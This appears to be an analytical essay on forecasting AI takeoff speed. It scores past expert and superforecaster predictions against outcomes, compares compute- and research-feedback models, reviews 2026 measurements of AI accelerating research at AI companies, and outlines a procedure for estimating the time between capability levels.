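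The largest surprise came in November, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, estimated that Anthropic was making AI progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times). METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Lifland and colleagues calculated from this that AI was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7, a level *AI 2027* had predicted for five months later. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive model-based forecast had given this less than a 4% chance.

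By this measure, *AI 2027* predicted slower progress than occurred. Anthropic took 19 months from the scenario's publication in April 2025 to reach a point the scenario had placed at 24 months, which is about 125% of the predicted pace. The estimate is rough and depends on one company, but it concerns the process that Davidson and others expect to drive takeoff.

### Which forecasters did best

Different groups answered the same questions at the same time only in the tournament and the monthly panel. In both, AI experts were more accurate about AI than superforecasters, and the public did worst or close to it. Superforecasters may rely on the rule that things usually change slowly. That rule works well for wars, elections and most of the tournament's questions.

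Company leaders are harder to score, because people remember their boldest statements. The anonymous website *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026) tracks some of the most prominent public predictions and marks four of the five settled ones as missed. The misses include Elon Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 and a prediction by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that AI would write 90% of code that year. Todd is kinder to company leaders, with a rule that whatever they expected within six months usually took six to eighteen. The two assessments are compatible, because a forecast that comes true a year late misses its deadline but may still be closer than a sceptic's forecast of ten years.

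In the tournament, individual forecasters could not beat a formula that continued the current trend, or even one that predicted no change. The median of many forecasts was considerably more accurate, but still did not beat the trend. However, many of the questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. A forecast of no change would have been very inaccurate for AI benchmarks. Forecasters could have done well on those by continuing the trend, but only if they chose the faster trend that began in 2024. Some people in the survey that Epoch AI scored underestimated Cybench scores because they thought about how hard the problems were and did not extend the trend.

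Accuracy on these short-range questions is weak evidence about whose view of takeoff to trust. In the survey of 421 people, those who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted benchmark scores no better than those who expected it later. In the tournament, short-range accuracy was almost uncorrelated with people's estimates of long-term risk. People who agree on next year's scores can still disagree about what those scores mean for automating research.

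### AI researchers and their milestones

Grace and others have asked AI researchers nearly identical questions in several large surveys since 2016. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the 2016 results. That survey asked when AI would be able to do each of 32 tasks, and a few dozen people gave estimates for each one. The table shows seven tasks whose outcomes are fairly clear, though the actual years are approximate because nobody ran an official test.

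| Task | Forecast in 2016 | Actual | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Play poker well enough to win the World Series | 2020 | 2019 | on time |
| Fold laundry as well and as fast as shop staff | 2022 | after 2023 | late |
| Write simple Python programs | 2024 | 2021 | early |
| Translate as well as a fluent amateur | 2024 | 2023 | on time |
| Write a good high-school history essay | 2026 | 2023 | early |
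| Match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition | 2050 | 2025 | very early |
| Prove theorems that top journals would publish | 2059 | 2026 | very early |

Apart from the laundry task, AI achieved the tasks in roughly the order the researchers expected. Even for the last row, the evidence is fairly strong. *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics* (Tao, 2026), published in September 2026, contains a declaration in which 25 Fields Medal winners acknowledged that AI could solve major outstanding problems in many fields of mathematics. The survey task also required AI to come up with the theorems itself, so a strict judge might wait a little longer before counting it as done.

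*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023. They gave most tasks an even chance of becoming feasible for AI within ten years. They expected the slowest task, solving a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, to take 27 years, until 2050. According to Todd, another survey of more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 put that date at about 2054.

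OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of these problems, Navier-Stokes, less than two years later. *OpenAI says it cracked Navier-Stokes, one of math's grand challenges* (Kahn, 2026) reported the result on 8 September 2026. The 2024 forecast was therefore 28 years too late, and it was four years later than the earlier forecast. The other groups did little better. Experts on the monthly panel gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve such a problem by 2027, and Todd gave it 7%.

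Other slow tasks from the 2023 survey are harder to score. The researchers expected AI to research and write a high-quality machine-learning paper in 2042. *No. 027* (Torres, 2026) describes a Google system called ScientistTwo that takes a problem from a human expert, runs the experiments and writes the paper. Its papers received higher marks than human papers accepted at leading conferences, but the reviewers were also AI systems. Electricians still install the electrical wiring in new houses, a task the researchers expected AI to do in 2040.

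### Every task, but not every job

The surveys also appear to contain a forecast of an extremely slow takeoff. The organisers ask when unaided machines will be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers (high-level machine intelligence) and, separately, when machines will be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply (full automation of labour). The table gives the year in which the combined forecast for each reaches a 50% chance.

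| Survey | Every task | Every occupation | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | about 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |

Taken literally, the results imply that machines will be able to do every task in a surgeon's job decades before they can do the job itself. Grace and colleagues call this gap surprising, because occupations consist of tasks, and say they don't know what causes it. The organisers asked different random groups about tasks and occupations, so no respondent necessarily held both views.

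The questions differ in several ways. Only the people asked about tasks were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Those asked about occupations first estimated when machines could replace truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers, and named a job they thought would be among the last to be automated. Thinking of particular jobs may have reminded them of obstacles, just as people allow more time for a task when they list its parts. They may also have been more likely to think of physical work.

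Some respondents may have answered a different question from the one asked. Both questions included an instruction to consider feasibility and ignore adoption. Yet *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a 2026 review of forecasting methods, describes full automation of labour as requiring economic deployment. A researcher hurrying through the survey could have read the question the same way. The gap would then partly reflect how long respondents expected employers to take to adopt AI.

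Forecasts also depend heavily on the format of the question. The organisers asked half of the respondents for the years by which a milestone would have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of having happened. They asked the other half for the chance that it would happen within fixed periods, usually 10, 20 and 50 years. In 2023, people answering in the first format expected machines to be able to do every task in 17 years, and those answering in the second expected it in 34. That is a larger difference than the 13-year shift in the combined date between 2022 and 2023. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, points out that the published dates also depend on how analysts fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves.

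The surveys can still show changes in opinion, because the organisers kept the wording nearly the same each time. But the 69-year gap is a poor guide to what AI researchers believe about takeoff speed.

### Late dates or long gaps?

In mathematics, forecasters got the gaps between milestones wrong as well as the dates. Respondents to the 2016 survey expected AI to match the best students in the Putnam competition 24 years after it could write a good history essay, but the actual gap was about two years. In 2023, researchers expected AI to match the best Putnam students by 2033 at the latest and to solve something like a Millennium Prize problem in 2050. That implied a gap of at least 17 years, but the actual gap was less than a year.

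Todd's FrontierMath forecasts show the same error over a shorter period. In them, the score takes three to four years to rise from 32% to 97%. AI passed 32% during 2025 and reached 94% in September 2026, so most of that rise took no more than 21 months.

These examples overstate the general pattern, because by 2026 we can tell that a forecast for 2050 was too late, but not that it was too early. Of the seven tasks from 2016, the two with distant dates both came decades early, but of the five due by 2026, two came early, two came roughly on time and one came late. The tasks that will take longest can't be scored yet, and researchers may have forecast some of them too early. The mathematics forecasts were far too late whatever happens to the others, but they are a small and unusual group. AI can practise mathematics and programming on huge numbers of problems with answers that a computer can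 check, which is not true of most work.

Between 2022 and 2023, the researchers moved their dates for 32 individual tasks one year earlier on average, and their date for AI that can do every task 13 years earlier. This shortened the expected gap between the typical task on the list and AI that can do everything by about 12 years, which suggests that they had come to see their earlier gap as too long. The revision is a change of opinion rather than an outcome, and it came soon after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4.

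*AI 2027* mostly erred the other way. If progress on its measures runs at 70–90% of the predicted pace, the real gaps between milestones are 11% to 43% longer than it predicted. The exception is how much AI speeds up AI research, which reached METR's estimated level sooner than the scenario predicted. Forecasters who expected slow progress have therefore tended to overestimate the gaps, while those who expected very fast progress have tended to underestimate them. We would expect this if people mainly misjudge the overall speed of progress.

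Nearly all of this evidence comes from 2022 to 2026, when companies were rapidly increasing spending on AI. A forecaster who always predicted faster progress than everyone else would have done well in those years without understanding anything about AI, but would have done badly after 1965. Since scores on many of the benchmarks rose together, the dozens of scored forecasts may amount to only a handful of independent tests.

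Benchmarks also leave out much of what people mean by takeoff. Epoch AI notes that the RE-Bench problems are tidy and give quick feedback, unlike research at an AI company with millions of lines of code. Forecasts of AI's wider effects have a mixed record. AI revenue grew much faster than almost anyone expected, and workers used AI for 5.7% of their tasks at the end of 2025, compared with a typical forecast of 4%. But most forecasters, including Todd, correctly expected no large effect on economic output or employment by now. AI reached many of its technical milestones years early while the economic ones stayed roughly on schedule, so the gap between them is proving longer than forecasters expected.

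## Estimating the time between AI capability levels

Recent AI forecasters have mostly misjudged the overall speed of progress, and that error carries over into every gap they predict between capability levels. People estimate takeoff speed either by asking forecasters for the dates of capability levels or the gaps between them, or by modelling how much research will speed up as AI does more of it. The models now also use measurements from inside AI companies.

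### Two dates or one question

Lifland and colleagues expect a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 and give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. These forecasts suggest a gap of a few months, but subtracting one date from the other may tell us very little, because the difference between two median dates can be far from the median gap.

Asking for the gap directly avoids this problem. In Müller and Bostrom's poll of 2012 and 2013, the median expert gave superintelligence a 10% chance of arriving within two years of human-level AI and a 75% chance within thirty. If the logarithm of the gap follows a bell curve, those answers imply a median gap of about 12 years. In 2023, Davidson thought the same step would probably take less than one year.

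The forecasting site Metaculus asks how many months will pass between the first weak form of general AI, defined by a list of tests, and the first superintelligence. Forecasters still have to rely on opinion, the method that did worst at predicting dates in Mullins's audit, and nobody can score their answers until takeoff is over.

### Davidson's model: how much computing power is left to go?

Davidson's model starts from effective compute, which is the computing power used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms. The user specifies how much effective compute AI needs to do all cognitive tasks, and how much less it needs to do 20% of them. The model then projects spending, chip performance and algorithmic efficiency year by year. These grow faster as AI takes over tasks in chip and software research. The output is the number of years between AI that can do 20% of cognitive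 tasks and AI that can do all of them.

Davidson's central assumption was that the higher level needs about 10,000 times as much effective compute as the lower one. If effective compute grew tenfold every year, closing that gap would take four years. If automation doubled the growth rate halfway through, the second half would take one year instead of two, and the total would be three years. Davidson's median estimate in 2023 was also about three years, with roughly a one in four chance of less than one year.

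Growth in spending, chips and algorithms can be measured, so this part of the model resembles the trend forecasts that did well in the audits. The factor of 10,000 is a judgement, based partly on analogies such as how ability varies with brain size. The estimated gap depends on this factor as much as on the trends. If the factor were 100 and growth rates stayed the same, the gap would be half as long.

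### The AI Futures Project's model: one level at a time

The AI Futures Project first estimates how much effective compute an Automated Coder needs. It originally did this by extrapolating from METR's measurements of the length of coding tasks that AI can complete. Lifland and colleagues now see large weaknesses in that method, because nobody knows how long a task AI must be able to complete before it can replace a company's programmers, or whether any finite length is enough.

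They now prefer to use coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers. They estimate how long it takes for uplift minus one to double, and continue that trend. In an invented example, engineers work three times as fast with current AI as without it, and would work 17 times as fast with an Automated Coder. Uplift minus one has to rise from 2 to 16, which takes three doublings. If each takes six months, the Automated Coder is 18 months away.

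For the later levels, the model tracks research taste, meaning skill at choosing which experiments to run. Better taste makes algorithms improve faster, which produces AI with better taste. The November 2026 update used this model and several simpler methods to estimate when a Superhuman AI Researcher will be developed.

| Method | Superhuman AI Researcher |
|---|---|
| Full model, keeping only simulated futures that match the current speed-up | February 2027 |
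| Research taste continues to improve at its recent pace | July or September 2027 |
| Each gain in benchmark performance speeds up research more than the last | July or December 2027 |
| AI's share of Anthropic's research work continues to grow | late 2027 |
| Staff's own estimates of their speed-up continue to rise | mid-2028 |

Several of these methods use data from the same company, so their agreement is less impressive than it looks. The earliest date also relies on the few simulated futures that matched the speed-up METR's report implied for November. When Lifland and colleagues also required a speed-up of 1.2 in May, the forecast moved later.

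All five rows estimate when a gap between capability levels starts, not how long it lasts. Forecasting much beyond a Superhuman AI Researcher requires modeling how automation changes the pace of research, which most of the simple methods don't do. A toy model by Davidson puts superintelligence about a year away, if improvements in software alone can sustain the acceleration.

### Forethought's model: can software improve itself?

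Forethought examined that condition in 2025, starting from the point when AI can do all the work of AI research and assuming that computing power stays fixed. Subsequent progress depends on *r*, the number of times software efficiency doubles when total research effort to date doubles. Better software lets the company run more or better AI researchers on the same chips, but each improvement is harder to find than the last.

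In a simple version, research output is proportional to software efficiency. Each doubling of efficiency then takes

2^(1/*r* − 1)

times as long as the one before. The table shows what this means if the first doubling takes a month.

| *r* | Each doubling takes | Ten doublings take |
|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 35% longer than the last | 53 months |
| 1 | the same time | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 11% less time | 6 months |
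| 2 | 29% less time | 3 months |

Forethought considered values of *r* from 0.4 to 3.6, with a midpoint of 1.2, and initial speed-ups from 2 to 32 times, and it set a limit on how far software can improve. It estimated about a 60% chance that a software intelligence explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten.

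The evidence for *r* comes from measurements of how fast algorithms improved as the number of researchers grew, but those researchers were human and had a growing supply of chips. As the table shows, a fairly modest error in *r* can change the estimated takeoff from six months to more than four years.

### How the methods compare

| Method | Main basis | Errors shared by both dates |
|---|---|---|
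| Subtracting dates | opinion, or two separate models | ignored |
| Asking for the gap | opinion | a common delay drops out |
| Davidson | measured growth and a judgement about the compute needed | included in each simulation |
| AI Futures Project | measured progress, staff reports and judgement | included in each simulation |
| Forethought | past returns to research and judgement about the initial speed-up | no dates needed |

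All three models measure performance rather than adoption. This is an advantage because forecasters in the audits found the effects of a technology harder to predict than the technology itself. However, the AI Futures Project has also tried using company revenue, which depends on customers as well as capability, to estimate when the Automated Coder will arrive.

The good record of trend extrapolation applies only partly to the models. In the audits, trend forecasters usually extrapolated the quantity they were forecasting. Here the measured quantity is effective compute or a benchmark score, and someone must still judge what level corresponds to a superhuman researcher. A forecaster who can predict a sensor's price has the same difficulty in predicting when most new cars will have one.

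### A ten-year gap worked by hand

Suppose the research needed to get from one level to the next would take ten years at today's pace. AI speeds up the work in stages, and each speed-up is relative to that pace.

| Part of the work | Time at today's pace | Speed-up | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 2 years | 2 times | 12 months |
| Second | 3 years | 5 times | 7 months |
| Third | 5 years | 20 times | 3 months |
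| Total | 10 years | | 22 months |

The general rule is to divide each part of the work by its own speed-up and add the results. The overall speed-up here is 5.4. Averaging the speed-ups, weighted by the amount of work, would give about 12 and a gap of only ten months, which is too short because the researchers spend most of their time at the slowest pace.

For the same reason, the large speed-ups at the end matter least. Raising the last speed-up from 20 to 100 shortens the gap by about two months, while lowering the first from 2 to 1.4 lengthens it by five months. If AI never more than doubles the pace, the gap is five years. The early speed-ups are also the first that people can measure.

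The ten-year estimate and the speed-ups must use the same baseline pace of research. If AI has already doubled that pace since 2025, a forecaster who estimates the remaining work at today's pace shouldn't apply the doubling again.

### How much AI is already speeding up research

OpenAI and Anthropic have both published measurements of how much research work AI does. In November, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reported on the company's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. According to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), in October the agents completed an estimated 46% of tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the estimate rose from 13% to 35%. The agents therefore had a higher estimated success rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks in October than on two-to-four-hour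 tasks in March.

Agents' success rate varied from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing the code that serves models to users. Researchers also choose which tasks to give agents. The success rate will understate progress if they assign harder tasks as agents improve, and overstate it if they learn to avoid tasks that agents fail.

OpenAI had reported that its agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day a human researcher worked. Popular AI's *OpenAI now runs 3.1 AI-agent workdays for every human research day* (2026) warns that this figure does not mean research is three times faster, because it measures running time, not results. An agent can spend eight hours on an experiment that produces no useful information.

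Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September, describes how much of the company's research AI performs. The Chinese technology site IT之家 (2026) explains the method in *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from its internal records and sorted them into a hierarchy with 378 categories at the most detailed level. Its AI model, Claude, investigated how people and AI did each kind of work, and a separate Claude model rated how far AI had taken over.

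AI led less than 1% of the work in February and about 26% by August. AI led a task if it could do most of it from a general instruction while people supervised. More than 90% of the work involved at least close collaboration with AI, but none was fully autonomous.

A logistic curve through 1% in February and 26% in August would reach 90% around February 2027. However, two points are weak evidence for a curve, and the last tasks may be much harder to automate than the first. AI could also lead 90% of the work while people still make the decisions that determine the pace of research.

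### From more help to faster progress

Neither company's task figures show how much faster AI itself is improving. METR tried to measure that in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines scores from many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that index scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous 19 months, with a 95% range of 1.5 to 2.8.

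Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers lowered the estimate to 1.4. An estimate can also depend heavily on when the faster trend is assumed to have begun. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*, an analysis of an earlier set of Anthropic's figures, reports a speed-up of 1.86 if the change came with one model and 4.28 if it came with the next.

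The cause of the acceleration is also hard to establish. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain it. But progress had sped up similarly before AI did much research. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that Epoch's index began growing 90% faster in April 2024, around when companies began training models to reason step by step. METR attributed most of the current acceleration to AI, but outsiders cannot check this judgement because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

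A new technique can raise the pace of progress once, whereas a feedback loop should keep raising it. Comparing one period with another cannot show which of them caused a speedup. If AI is driving it, progress should be faster still the following year.

Forecasters disagree widely about how much faster researchers must work to double the pace of AI progress. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works through the calculation:

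1. Progress comes from training compute as well as better algorithms. If each normally contributes half and compute growth doesn't change, algorithms must improve three times as fast to double the total. If compute contributes only a third, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3.
2. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the labour speed-up must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or 4 to 9 times.
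3. Faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner, so after several months the required speed-up is higher still, perhaps 10 times.

Anthropic's staff informally reported a speed-up of about 12 times, which fits this estimate well. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* suggests a speed-up of about 5 times would be enough, and that the AI Futures Project's model implies about 8 times. It also quotes an estimate from Anthropic that amounts to roughly 40 times.

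These differences matter more for the future than for the present. AI that makes researchers 40 times faster would transform the field if a fivefold labour speed-up is enough to double progress, but it would only double the pace if doubling takes a fortyfold speed-up. Cotra's simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year, but the second step assumes a square-root rule that nobody has tested at such speeds.

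Many people moved their forecasts earlier after METR's report. Mowshowitz notes, for example, that the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030. Because these forecasters were responding to the same report, their agreement adds little evidence beyond the report itself.

### Do other technologies tell us anything?

The strongest reason to ignore the historical record is that past technologies did not do the research that improved them. If AI becomes the research workforce, each improvement adds to the workforce that makes the next one, and the gaps between later capability levels could be far shorter than any in the old surveys.

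This objection is largely right about the length of gaps. There is no reason to expect the time between two levels of AI to resemble the time between two kinds of solar cell, and a correction based on the audits cannot account for a feedback loop that the audited technologies lacked.

Computer chips are a partial exception, because engineers have long used computers to design them. Yet the number of components on a chip kept doubling at a fairly steady rate. The economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues found in 2020 that each doubling required more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Better tools helped, but the problems became harder about as fast. Chips show that a technology can help to improve itself for decades without an explosion, though the comparison with AI is limited because people still did most of the thinking and had to build each new generation in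 expensive factories.

The record of scored foresight exercises is better evidence about forecasters than about AI takeoff speed. Experts may misjudge the pace of a whole field, rely on the same mistaken assumption for several milestones, or change their answers when a question is reworded. They can make these errors whether or not the technology does its own research. If it does, the feedback loop makes some of the errors worse, because a small mistake about the loop's strength grows with every step.

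### The case for a slower takeoff

Ramez Naam, a technology writer who foresaw the fall in solar prices, estimates in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that the loop would need to be about 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. On a scale where 1 is just enough, that puts it at 0.1 to 0.2. Naam expects very rapid progress, but argues that companies already need exponentially more resources to maintain the pace, and may need better AI just to avoid slowing down.

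Naam published that estimate in September, before METR's report. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026), published in November, uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that benchmarks greatly exaggerate what AI can do in real research. METR's benchmark trend, when extended, suggests that the best AI in September could complete tasks of nearly 27 hours with 80% reliability. Naam calculates from the companies' own work that the comparable figure is about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 at Google. OpenAI's internal figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the forecasts implied.

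Part of the difference comes from requiring 80% reliability. OpenAI's agents succeed on nearly half of the tasks that take two to four hours, so they are much more capable than the 12-minute figure suggests. Some real tasks may also be impossible for anyone, and if a quarter were, no agent could reach 80% at any task length. Naam discusses this objection and another, that Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google. But reliability still matters, because having to find an unreliable agent's mistakes slows research down.

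Experiments are another possible limit. If a quarter of a project's time goes into waiting for training runs, even infinitely fast researchers could finish it only four times as fast, unless they found ways to learn more from smaller runs. The square-root rule in Cotra's calculation has no such ceiling. Lifland and Kokotajlo also expect growth in training compute and in the number of human researchers to slow, which would delay takeoff if AI didn't compensate. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, a period that covers more than half of the gap in the worked example.

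In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, even if laboratory methods improve quickly. They separate progress in methods from the development of useful products and from their adoption, and argue that each stage has its own speed limit. Where mistakes are dangerous, as in driving or medicine, developers have to learn from real use in small, cautious steps. Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity. Factories took about forty years to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign buildings and retrain workers.

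They also doubt that intelligence is a single scale on which AI can quickly surpass people. They care more about power, meaning the ability to change the world, and point out that people gain power by using tools, including AI.

The audits support much of this argument, but it applies most strongly to takeoff in impact. A company that uses AI to improve its own AI doesn't have to persuade a hospital or wait for a regulator. Anthropic's shift from less than 1% to 26% of research work in six months was a very fast form of adoption. The disagreement about capability therefore depends on whether AI can learn what it needs inside a data centre or also needs long experience of the outside world.

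### How long AI took to cross the human range

Past results, rather than forecasts, show how long AI took to progress from ordinary to exceptional human skill at particular tasks. AI Impacts has collected several cases, including the first three in the table. The fourth is competitive programming, where DeepMind's AlphaCode performed about as well as the median contestant in 2022 and an OpenAI system solved more problems than any human team at the 2025 world finals for university students.

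| Task | Starting level | Final level | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | beginner | better than any person | about 49 years |
| Go | beginner | better than any person | more than 30 years |
| Classifying photographs | untrained person | trained person | 3 years |
| Programming contests | median contestant | better than any finalist team | about 3½ years |

These times contradict the idea that AI must pass quickly through the human range because people differ so little from one another. In chess, even the last part of that range took 14 years, from 1983, when a computer first earned the title of master in the United States, to 1997, when one first beat the world champion in a match.

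More recent crossings of the human range were faster, but they began higher up in it and had far more money behind them. One of the most relevant examples is a benchmark that tests whether AI can reproduce published research results, which is easier than deciding which results to look for. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that AI succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and reached the top of the scale fifteen months later.

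AI also crosses the range faster on a single task than on a whole set of tasks. To match top experts at virtually everything, it has to cross the range in every necessary skill, including the slowest. If most skills take two years and one takes eight, the full crossing takes at least eight years.

### A procedure for estimating a gap

**Forecasters should define both levels by tests.** The first level could require outside evaluators to find that AI has doubled the pace of a company's progress for six months. The second could require AI's work to beat that of leading specialists in at least 90% of blind comparisons on new tasks from twenty professions. The definitions should state who runs the tests, how reliable the AI must be and whether people may help it.

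Thresholds near the current level need particular care because a small disagreement over whether AI has crossed one could move the estimated start of takeoff by months. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes Anthropic's public statement in August that AI had sped up its research, but not yet by a factor of two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one indicator in the private version of Anthropic's report. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the evaluators thought it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

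Forecasters can estimate the time between two capability levels directly, then by subtraction. For the direct estimate, they divide the remaining work into parts and give each a speed-up, as in the ten-year example. Separately, they write down several complete futures, each with a probability and a date for each level, and subtract the dates within each future before finding the median. If the two methods give very different answers, forecasters should look for the assumption that differs instead of averaging them. The direct estimate may have left out a slow step, such as building data centres, that the dated futures include.

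Estimating the time between two AI capability levels requires working out which errors their forecast dates share. A lawsuit may delay both levels equally and leave the gap unchanged, but a mistake about the speed of research changes the gap as well as the dates. Some errors also compound. If the remaining problems are harder than expected, there will be more work to do, and AI will probably speed it up less.

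**The estimate needs a wide range.** The worked example gave 22 months. Suppose the forecaster is typically wrong by a factor of two about the amount of work, and by another factor of two about the average speed-up. If these errors are independent, the estimate of the gap is typically wrong by a factor of 2.7, and a 90% range runs from about four months to nine years. If the errors always push the estimate in the same direction, the range runs from about two months to 18 years.

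The forecaster's range for the time between two levels should be wide, because in 2023 AI researchers expected at least 17 years between two mathematical milestones that turned out to be less than a year apart. The forecaster should also separately state the chance that the second level never arrives, or that governments or companies deliberately stop before it.

**Dated checkpoints can test the estimate.** If the gap in the worked example begins in January 2027, research should run at twice today's pace during 2027 and five times today's pace by early 2028, and the second level should follow around November 2028. If outside evaluators find in early 2028 that the pace is still only double, eight years' worth of work at today's pace remains, which would take another four years. If the pace reaches five times today's by July 2027, nine years' worth remains, and the second level could arrive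 a little over a year later, even if the 20-fold speed-up still begins only when half the work is done.
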